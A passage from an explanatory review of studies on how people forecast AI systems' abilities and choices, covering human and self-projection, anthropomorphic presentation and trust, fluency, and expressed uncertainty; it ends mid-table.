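When people did change their minds, they did so in fairly regular ways. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on most of the judgments and tested it on 492 further pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

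People can generalize in a consistent way and still make wrong predictions. In one example, Llama-2, a language model from Meta, was given a puzzle about soccer players who keep trading positions and correctly worked out where one player ended up. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle about another player, but it got that one wrong.

Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses scientists who use language models in place of human participants. A model can define "metaphor" correctly but be poor at picking out the metaphors in a text, which would be easy for a person who understood the definition. Someone who tested only the definition would therefore overestimate how well the model can identify metaphors.

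### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues used two imaginary math models to show that a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people give it. They argue that this is a particular risk when mistakes have serious consequences, because a capable model's correct answers can make people overconfident.

Researchers scored how well people's beliefs about eight models matched the models' answers. The score depends on how likely a model must seem to succeed on a question before the user gives it that question. A user with a 50% threshold treats a mistake as no worse than failing to use the model when it would have been right, while a user with a 99% threshold treats a mistake as 99 times as bad. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and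 GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Nobody in the study gave a model any work to do, and the beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates of what people would think. The scores for the cautious user are also very close together. The researchers adjusted the scores for how many answers each model got wrong, so at the 99% threshold the score mostly reflects how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and hardly reflects how many such questions there are. People might be slightly less wary of GPT-4's mistakes than of Alpaca's and still run into fewer of them, because GPT-4 makes fewer. The study supports the claim that GPT-4's right answers can make people overconfident, but it does not show that cautious users would have been better off with Alpaca.

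### Forecasting choices

Many decisions, such as how much to bet or give away, depend on a person's preferences and have no correct answer, so anyone who lets an AI agent make them needs to know what it is likely to choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people in the United States made nine such decisions for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user in the same nine problems and one new one. Participants read the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. They did not know that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

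One of the problems was the dictator game, in which a person receives 100 tokens and decides how many to give to a stranger. Participants gave 27.27 tokens on average and forecast that the chatbot would give 31.68. GPT-4o gave 48.94, close to an even split. He and colleagues used a measure called relative prediction accuracy to find out whether such forecasts were closer to the AI system's choices or to people's own:

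relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |forecast − AI choice| / (|forecast − AI choice| + |forecast − human choice|)

All the quantities are averages, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. In the dictator game, the forecast was 17.26 tokens away from GPT-4o's choice and 4.41 away from people's own choice, so the score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or 0.20. A score of 1 would be a perfect forecast of the AI system, and 0 would mean that participants had forecast exactly what people themselves chose. The researchers specified this formula and a sample of 300 in a public plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), which they registered before collecting any data.

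The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Six of them were:

| Problem | People's own choice | Forecast for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.11 |
| Bet part of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.15 |
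| Bet part of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.16 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.08 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants expected the chatbot to cooperate about half the time, roughly as often as they did, but GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time. The tendency to expect a chatbot to choose as people do, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection, is human projection applied to choices instead of to success and failure.

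The measure can score a worse forecast higher than a better one because it ignores direction. In the bet with a 35% chance of winning, GPT-4o bet much less than people did, but participants expected it to bet more than people did. Their forecast scored 0.15. Forecasting their own average bet would have been more accurate but would have scored 0.

The scores also depend on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models, and in the dictator game GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. Participants' forecast of 31.68 was almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini, scoring 0.94. Most of the scores for the other models were well below 0.5, so human projection was a poor guide to them as well. But participants didn't know which model they were forecasting, and the models differed so much that no single forecast could have been right for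 all of them.

### Expecting it to choose as oneself would

Participants who were more generous or more willing to take risks expected the chatbot to be so too. For every ten more tokens that participants gave away in the 100-token dictator game, they forecast that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. This pattern, which He and colleagues call self-projection, appeared in all nine problems. GPT-4o's average choice did not depend on who was forecasting it, so the differing forecasts of generous and stingy participants could not both be right.

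People seem to have attributed their own generosity to the chatbot, rather than just remembering their own answers and typing in something similar. The researchers tested this with the additional problem, a dictator game with 200 tokens that participants had never played themselves. People who had been generous in the other dictator games expected the chatbot to be more generous in this one too, while their choices about bets were much weaker predictors of their forecasts.

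People project their own choices onto other people as well as onto AI. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted what other people would choose. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, and slightly more in most problems, but their average forecasts were much more accurate. In the 100-token dictator game, they gave an average of 20.13 tokens and predicted that others would give 23.93, an error of less than 4 tokens. The average forecast for GPT-4o was off by 17 tokens.

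Projecting one's own choices does less harm when predicting other people, because a group's own choices are a fair sample of what people choose. Generous participants guess too high and stingy ones too low, but their average guess is about right. If an AI system's choices differ from people's, the average guess is wrong too. The two groups of participants differed in age and other respects, so the comparison is inexact, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

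Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used generative AI on at least two days a week projected about as much as those who used it less, and their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who paid for a subscription did no better. Frequent users may project modestly less, but the estimates rule out that they don't project at all. Everyday use probably teaches people little about such choices, since someone who asks ChatGPT to edit emails doesn't see how it would divide money with a stranger. Errors in forecasting GPT-4o were about 15% smaller among the 11% of participants whom the researchers' software detected copying text from the page, perhaps because some of them had asked a chatbot.

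### How better alignment can hurt users

He and colleagues also modeled how these mistakes could affect people who delegate. A user has to make a decision, such as how much to give to an unfamiliar charity, without knowing the details. The user can study the case, which takes time and effort, choose a default amount, or let an AI system decide. A better-aligned system, whose choices are closer to what people would want, can harm this user instead of helping if the user underestimates how far its choices still are from the right ones.

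Suppose a user loses 100 points on average by accepting the default, and loses the square of a choice's distance from the ideal one by delegating. A system's choices are off by 21, so delegating would lose the user 441 points. The user thinks the choices are off by only half as much, so they expect to lose about 110 points and sensibly prefer the default. The developer then improves the system so that its choices are off by 19. Delegating would now lose the user 361 points, but they expect to lose only about 90. If they would lose more than that by studying the case themselves, they delegate and lose 361 points instead of 100. The improvement leaves the user worse off because it persuades them to delegate while the system is still worse than the default. A user who saw the system's errors accurately would not have delegated to either version.

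Self-projection can also lead people to delegate too much, because they think a system shares their tastes more than it does. People with somewhat unusual tastes may not notice the mismatch, and can end up worse off than people with very unusual tastes, who may notice it and decide for themselves. These results come only from the mathematical model. Nobody in the experiment delegated a decision, so it is unknown how often such losses occur.

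### What the errors have to do with presentation

None of these experiments shows that humanlike cues cause people to forecast badly. All the participants who predicted ChatGPT's math saw the same introduction to it. Participants in Vafa and colleagues' study judged an unnamed model. Those who predicted GPT-4o's choices read dry instructions and did not talk to it. Everyone in the parenting study saw the same chatbot, and the experiment varied how humanlike its mistakes were but not its name, voice or tone.

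People may project because they know more about people than about language models, or because they believe that developers design AI systems to act as people do. Both reasons would apply even to a system with no name or personality. Dreyfuss and Raux varied the humanlike cues in a separate experiment by describing the same AI system in either humanlike or plain terms.

### Newer models

All the systems in these studies are now old. Dreyfuss and Raux used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, the best model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. People's forecasting errors will not be exactly the same for newer systems. For example, if a model answered every school math question correctly, forecasts of 100% would be right, and only people's doubts about the hard questions would be wrong.

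Newer models have still failed at things that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results from July 2026 on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, though later models may do much better. Someone who had used Claude Fable 5 for difficult programming would have had little reason to expect its score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, describes how a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell in advance where it is reliable.

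Self-projection is more likely to persist, as He and colleagues also expect, because it can occur whenever people with different preferences forecast the same response, however good that response is. It could become less of a mistake as assistants adapt to individual users, because they might then choose more as those users would.

Direct repeats of these forecasting experiments with newer models are hard to find. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses the dictator game again, but measures what people think a language model *ought* to do when it acts for someone, which can differ from what they think it will do. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compares forecasts with results. People expected an AI system's help to save them about 69 seconds per task, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no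 measurable difference on easy ones. However, this is a forecast of time saved, which people could get wrong by misjudging their own speed as well as the system.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of human projection. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. They varied how many attempts failed (one, three or five) and whether the failures were on the simplest or most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A higher bid suggests that the person expects more successes, although it also depends on how much they dislike risk.

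People bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had reasoned about the tool as the tutor did about the student, failures on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more than failures on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams.

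This result counts against strong human projection in that setting, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be around 3 cents, which is about the effect of two additional failures by the tool. The participants also had an unusually good chance to learn where the tool failed, because they saw the diagrams in order of increasing or decreasing complexity and all the failures came at one end of the sequence. In Dreyfuss and Raux's math experiment, by contrast, people saw one example and had to guess the rest.

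Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a system whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike a person's, as long as the pattern is clear. A calculator multiplies long numbers faster than a person can but can't hold a conversation, and people rely on it without difficulty because they know what it will and won't do.

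## Does a humanlike presentation make forecasts worse?

Some evidence suggests that it does, but the most direct comes from one small experiment. Participants who saw an AI system presented as humanlike expected more of it than those who saw the same system presented as a "black box", and they more often gave it work that people did better. Most other experiments on humanlike cues measured trust. Several found that the cues made a system seem more human without making users trust it more.

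### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux ran the experiment online in August 2024 with 117 people, who had to decide whether a person or an AI system should solve each of a series of math problems. For 59 of them, the system was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo. The instructions described it in the active voice, and a sample answer appeared bit by bit, as if someone were typing it. For the other 58, the instructions called the system a "black box", described it in the passive voice and left out any reference to a human. In both groups, the system's answers were ones that ChatGPT had given in the researchers' earlier work.

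People solved 78% of the blue problems, which were at grade-school level, and 23% of the green ones, which were at high-school level. The AI system solved 66% of each. It made sense to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the system, but participants had to find this out for themselves. At the start, they saw six examples of each color. For one example of each, they also learned how many people had solved it and that the system had solved it.

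Participants then assigned 60 problems, 30 of each color, one at a time. After each choice they saw whether the person or the system had got it right, and earned three cents if so. Finally, for up to two dollars, they decided who should solve ten more blue problems and who should solve ten more green ones.

People were better at the blue problems, so the best choice was to use people for blue and the system for green. In the Morgan group, 55% chose this, compared with 73% of the black box group. Another 34% of the Morgan group over-adopted the system by giving it both sets, compared with 15% of the black box group.

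These percentages stand for few people. About 20 participants over-adopted in one group and 9 in the other. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 59 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 58) ≈ 0.077

so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 4 to 34 points. The interval for the best choice is just as wide, from about 1 to 35 points. The black box description probably reduced over-adoption, but the size of the effect could be anything from slight to very large.

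An earlier, larger sample supports the first result but not the second. Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment with 309 people, without telling them which problems came from grade school. Over-adoption was also lower with the black box in that sample, as the researchers had predicted in advance, but the best choice was no more common. Judging by their estimates of how well people would do, many participants had mixed up which color was harder for people. When the researchers redefined the best choice using each participant's own view of which color was harder, the black box group did make it more often. They then added the school-level labels and recruited the 117. This change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the first results, so the gain in best choices is less certain than the fall in over-adoption.

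### How much the choice mattered

The success rates show what each choice was worth over the final 20 problems.

| Who solves the problems | Calculation | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People solve blue, AI solves green | 7.8 + 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI solves everything | 6.6 + 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People solve everything | 7.8 + 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI solves blue, people solve green | 6.6 + 2.3 | 8.9 |

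Over-adoption reduced the number of right answers by 1.2, while refusing to use the system at all reduced it by 4.3. The black box description raised the group average by about 0.2 right answers out of 20, because it changed the decision of only about one person in five and each mistake had little effect on the score. The gain was at most about 0.3, depending on what the few remaining participants chose.

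The mistake would do more harm if the system were worse at easy work. If it solved only 30% of the blue problems, giving it every problem would yield 9.6 right answers, fewer than people would get without using it. But people would also see it fail more often during practice, so fewer of them might make the mistake.

### Better judgment or plain pessimism?

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to human projection. They argue that humanlike cues make people more likely to judge an AI system by a single level of ability, and so to expect that Morgan, which beats people on the green problems, will also beat them on the blue ones. People who see a black box have less reason to assume this.

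A simpler explanation is that the black box description made people expect less of the system. Someone who knows how well people do will make the best choice if they estimate the system's success rate at anywhere from 23% to 78%. Because the true rate is 66%, they can underrate the system by 40 points and still choose correctly, but overrating it by more than 12 points leads to over-adoption. The researchers chose success rates that would make over-adoption likely. That was reasonable for testing their theory, but it also meant that people who were merely pessimistic about the system could appear to have judged it well.

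The black box group was in fact more pessimistic. Participants estimated the success rates at the start and end of practice, and earned five cents for each accurate estimate. Their average estimates, in percent, were:

| | True rate | Morgan group, start | Black box group, start | Morgan group, end | Black box group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on blue (easy) | 66 | 89 | 75 | 71 | 61 |
| AI on green (hard) | 66 | 79 | 63 | 70 | 65 |
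| People on blue (easy) | 78 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 69 |
| People on green (hard) | 23 | 53 | 49 | 48 | 42 |

At the start, the Morgan group overestimated the system by 23 points on blue problems and 13 on green ones. The black box group was 9 points too high on blue and 3 too low on green. The average forecast was much worse with the humanlike presentation, but only because the system was not as good as people expected. If it had solved 85% of both kinds, the Morgan group would have been off by 4 and 6 points and the black box group by 10 and 22. People would then have done best by giving the system every problem, and underestimating it would have led to fewer right answers.

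By the end, practice had removed most of this difference in accuracy. The Morgan group's estimates were 5 and 4 points too high, and the black box group's were 5 and 1 points too low. On blue problems, though, these small errors led the Morgan group to rate the system and people almost equally, while the black box group put people about 8 points ahead. Averages can't show what each participant believed, but lowering everyone's opinion of the system by ten points could have moved many participants from over-adoption to the best choice.

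Pessimism may also have persisted because pessimistic participants tried the system less often. The black box group gave the system an average of 9.5 of the 30 blue problems, compared with 14.2 in the Morgan group. Someone who tries a system on three problems, sees two failures and stops will keep a low opinion of it, whether or not that opinion is accurate.

Dreyfuss and Raux partly answer this objection by adjusting for participants' starting estimates. The gap in over-adoption stayed at about 20 points, so the black box group's lower starting estimates don't seem to explain it. But the adjustment doesn't account for participants' estimates at the time of the final decision, which still differed by 10 points on blue problems.

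The researchers' other reply concerns the correlation between people's estimates for easy and hard problems. If the black box only lowered everyone's estimates by ten points, the correlation would stay the same. If it weakened human projection, the correlation should be weaker, because people would no longer base both estimates on one level of ability.

People's estimates for easy and hard problems became less closely linked with practice. In the larger, earlier sample, people in the Morgan group who started out ten points more optimistic about easy problems were 4.5 points more optimistic about hard ones, compared with 1.5 points in the black box group. By the end of practice, these figures had fallen to 2.6 points in the Morgan group and 0.7 in the black box group.

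This is the best evidence that the presentation changed how people reasoned as well as how optimistic they were, but it isn't conclusive. The difference at the end was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 4.1, so it could be due to chance. Guessing also weakens the link between estimates for the two kinds of problem, even when people understand the system no better. Someone with no idea what a black box can do might enter 75 for one kind and 60 for the other.

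The theory makes a further prediction that could help distinguish weaker human projection from pessimism. If a plainer presentation weakens projection, fewer people should give the system everything, and fewer should give it nothing. Pessimism should make giving it nothing more common, if it affects that choice at all. But only about six people in the Morgan group and seven in the black box group chose anything other than over-adoption or the best split, which is too few to tell.

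Even if human projection is the right explanation, we can't tell which cue was responsible, because the name, logo, typing effect and active voice all appeared together. The descriptions also differed in other ways. Participants read that Morgan used "currently available LLM-technology", which gives some idea of what it can do. "Black box" is a common term for a device with hidden workings, and may sound like a warning. The experiment had no third group that saw an unnamed AI system with an ordinary description, so we don't know whether the Morgan description raised expectations or the black box description lowered them. It would also help to repeat the test with several systems, some better than people at the easy problems and some worse, so that pessimists would do well only with the weaker systems.

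### A voice, a name and the word "I"

Other researchers have varied humanlike cues to study trust. Their results can at least show whether a cue changes users' opinion of a system.

Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a recording of a woman's voice delivered much the same script. After one course, participants answered eight questions about trust. On the next, another car pulled out and hit theirs in a nearly unavoidable crash. The researchers treated a smaller rise in heart rate and a less startled reaction as signs of trust.

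People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation on all the measures combined. The questionnaire alone showed no significant difference between the two groups, so the result depends heavily on how people reacted to the crash. Staying calm may be a sign of trust, but a pleasant voice could also relax people without changing what they expect of the car.

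One of the eight questions, about how confident people were that the car would drive the next course safely, came close to a request for a forecast. Waytz and colleagues averaged it with the other seven. They could not have scored it fairly on its own, because they had programmed the crash into the next course and made it the other driver's fault.

Their measure of anthropomorphism is also a problem, because it was largely about how good the car is at driving. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. The researchers found that anthropomorphism statistically accounted for the rise in trust, but this may mean little more than that people trust a car they consider competent.

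With language models, the effect depends on the cue. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some people only read them while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. Each answer began by saying that either "I" or "the system" had found the information.

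The voice made the chatbot seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, although the answers were identical. The word "I" had no overall effect on either rating. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to believe a system that talks like a person. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the chatbot overall, and with one minor exception, neither changed whether people said they would check its answers elsewhere.

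So a voice can raise people's opinion of an answer without any change in its quality. However, Cohn and colleagues asked people about answers they had just received, not about the next one. The rating scale ran from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate", so the ratings can't be compared directly with the percentage of answers that were right. Listeners may have overrated the answers, or readers may have underrated them. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, studied the same two cues, voice and the word "I", with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research's summary, the voice raised perceived humanlikeness and accuracy in all generations, while "I" had no across-the-board effect.

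### Seeming human and being trusted

People who find a system more humanlike also tend to trust it more, even in experiments where the humanlike cues themselves have no effect on trust. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and either the name David or a botlike code. It wrote in either a friendly, chatty style or a distant, machinelike one.

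The chatty style made the adviser seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale. The photograph added about 0.20 points and the name almost nothing. None of the cues significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. But whichever version they saw, people who rated the adviser as more humanlike had more trust in its competence (a correlation of 0.39) and its goodwill (0.59).

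Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, but the correlation could have another cause. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may give high marks on every question afterwards, including those about humanlikeness and trust. The lack of a direct effect is only weak evidence against their conclusion, though, because the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Each additional point of perceived humanlikeness went with 0.40 points more trust in the adviser's goodwill. Even if that link were entirely causal, the chatty style would have raised this trust by only about 0.12 points, and the margin of error for such a comparison was about 0.13 points.

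People's trust in the adviser was also a poor guide to how risky they thought its advice was. Those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more but rated its recommended investment as very slightly riskier.

The results were similar in the 2024 study with the 20 set questions. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike rated it as more trustworthy, but neither the voice nor the word "I" affected the trust rating. Part of the correlation comes from the questionnaire, because the anthropomorphism score included competence as one of its five traits.

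### Humanlike but no more capable

In the largest of these experiments, a humanlike presentation didn't make the system seem more capable, as it usually should if it makes people overestimate the system. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times. The researchers also told it to be warm, ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji, answered at a steady pace and kept mainly to facts.

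People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale, but not significantly higher for competence or intelligence. They also played a trust game in which they could hand over up to 100 points. In the usual version of this game, the amount handed over grows and the receiver decides how much to give back. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version, and statistical tests ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

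The game comes closer to measuring a forecast than a questionnaire does, because the amount someone hands over depends partly on how much they expect to get back, though it also depends on their generosity and willingness to take risks. A short chat about food gives people little idea of how a chatbot would share points, so they may have relied on their general opinion of AI, whichever version they had used.

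The average also hides some differences between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike design raised self-reported trust, while in Japan one humanlike version lowered it. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

An earlier part of the same research suggests why people can judge how human a chatbot seems so separately from how capable it seems. After similar chats, 1,100 people in ten countries explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 22% its response speed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence. A designer can change the pace and tone of a conversation without giving users any new reason to think the chatbot is good at arithmetic. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and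 Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, also found a separation across more than 2,000 interactions. People trusted a model more when it seemed more competent, but competence did not predict how human it seemed, whereas warmth predicted both.

This seems to conflict with the results for Morgan, which people expected to solve more problems than the black box. Presentation may matter most before people have seen a system work. Everyone in the multi-country experiment talked to GPT-4o before rating it, whereas participants first estimated Morgan's success from a description and a few examples. The Morgan group's estimates became more accurate with practice, falling from 89% to 71% on the easy problems. Morgan's humanlike cues may instead have had little effect, and the words "black box" may have made the other group wary.

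### When expectations meet failure

If humanlike cues raise expectations, they should also make failures more disappointing. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic and colleagues (2022) analyzed a large set of customer-service records from a telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers were already angry when they reached a chatbot, making it more humanlike lowered their satisfaction and their opinion of the company. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect.

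Their explanation is that a humanlike chatbot leads people to expect more effective help, and that angry customers react badly when they don't get it. If so, the cues made people's forecasts too optimistic. But satisfaction measures forecasts only indirectly, and the effect was limited to angry customers. Calm customers may have had the same inflated expectations and minded less when they weren't met, or they may have had more realistic expectations.

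In the driving experiment, by contrast, people blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless self-driving car. Waytz and colleagues had predicted this because another driver caused the crash, and people tend to excuse a driver they consider competent when someone else hits them. When a chatbot can't correct a phone bill, there is no one else to blame. A humanlike presentation might therefore protect a system's reputation when something else causes the failure and damage it when the system is plainly at fault, but neither study compared the two situations.

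### Showing that answers vary

A chatbot that gives one answer at a time resembles a person in conversation, and users do not see that the same question could have produced a different answer. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried removing this humanlike feature. They showed 19 people at a university both a single GPT-4 answer to a question and sets of ten answers, and told them to imagine they had asked the same question ten separate times.

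One question asked which of three women has an older brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. GPT-4 sometimes answered Clarissa, which is right, and sometimes Keira, who can't have an older brother because she is the oldest. Someone who saw only one of the wrong answers would have had no sign that the model might answer differently the next time.

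Seeing ten answers did not significantly change participants' ratings of trust or humanlikeness, but with 19 people the study could have detected only a large effect. In their comments, several participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the model was reliable. Agreement is a reasonable basis for a forecast, although a model can make the same mistake ten times. One participant thought the varied answers about who invented the lightbulb showed how knowledgeable the model was, whether or not all the facts in them were true.

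## Do fluent answers and visible reasoning help users judge what comes next?

Someone who sees a single answer from an AI system can judge it only by its content and wording, and mostly by its wording if they don't know the subject. People tend to judge text that is easy to read as more credible and of higher quality, whatever its content. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information processing fluency. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more readable financial disclosures increased readers' confidence in them.

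It is sensible to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge in people, because those who don't know a subject tend to hesitate, contradict themselves or stay vague when they explain it. Suppose half the people in an office know the answer to a tax question, and that 80% of those who know it can give a fluent explanation, compared with 20% of those who are making it up. Someone who hears a fluent explanation should then raise their estimate of the chance that it is right from 50% to 80%. A language model, however, writes fluently about nearly everything. If it is right half the time, and is fluent 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, a fluent answer still has only a 50% chance of being right.

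Users who judge a system's knowledge by its fluency can mispredict its later answers as well as misjudge the current one. For example, a user who takes a smooth but wrong answer as a sign that the system knows tax law will expect it to get the next tax question right too.

### Right and wrong answers that read alike

Language models produce some information about how likely an answer is to be right, but users don't normally see it. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability the model gives each option. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call the probability of the chosen option the model's confidence. They tested whether readers could tell from a model's explanations which answers had high confidence.

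Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics and world history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. The others were trivia questions, which a small version of GPT-4o answered in a few words. For these, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

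The researchers compared readers with models in two ways. To measure calibration, they sorted the ratings into bands by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of ratings in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers correct|

If a reader is 90% confident in ten answers, six of which are right, and 50% confident in ten others, five of which are right, the errors are 30 points and 0, and the average is 15. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's own. Readers' error was much larger than the model's for all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers were off by about 29 points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

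The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Using the model's confidence | Using readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
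| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The choice of questions probably made the overconfidence look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who believes these models are usually right would have judged their accuracy better on a typical set of questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a wide range of confidence should have made the doubtful answers easier to pick out.

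In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how much doubt they expressed. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, the bare answer, gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after bare answers. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

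Readers were most confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am sure", less confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still when it began with "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as those for a low-confidence answer with an "I am not sure" explanation. Both gaps were smaller in this subset than with the default explanations.

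The result is a simulation from existing ratings, because nobody in the experiment used a system with matched wording throughout. Better judgment also didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and these were no more accurate in the matched subset. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better when they suspected a mistake. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Users who can look things up could benefit more from suspecting a mistake.

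Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model with fairly accurate internal probabilities writes confident explanations of doubtful answers. First, developers train models on people's ratings, and people like long, detailed explanations. Second, once the model has written an answer, text that supports it is the most likely to follow. The researchers' prompts also show that an explanation can be only loosely connected to the answer. When they told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a physics question it had answered correctly, it wrote that two carts might be moving in different directions, although in the question the carts had stuck together.

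### "I'm not sure, but"

A few words of doubt can greatly reduce how often people rely on an answer when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". This was a simulated trivia task, and the answers did not come from a real model.

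*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used more realistic answers and let people check them. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and attributed to "AI system A", a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. Half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" in one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" in another.

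| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
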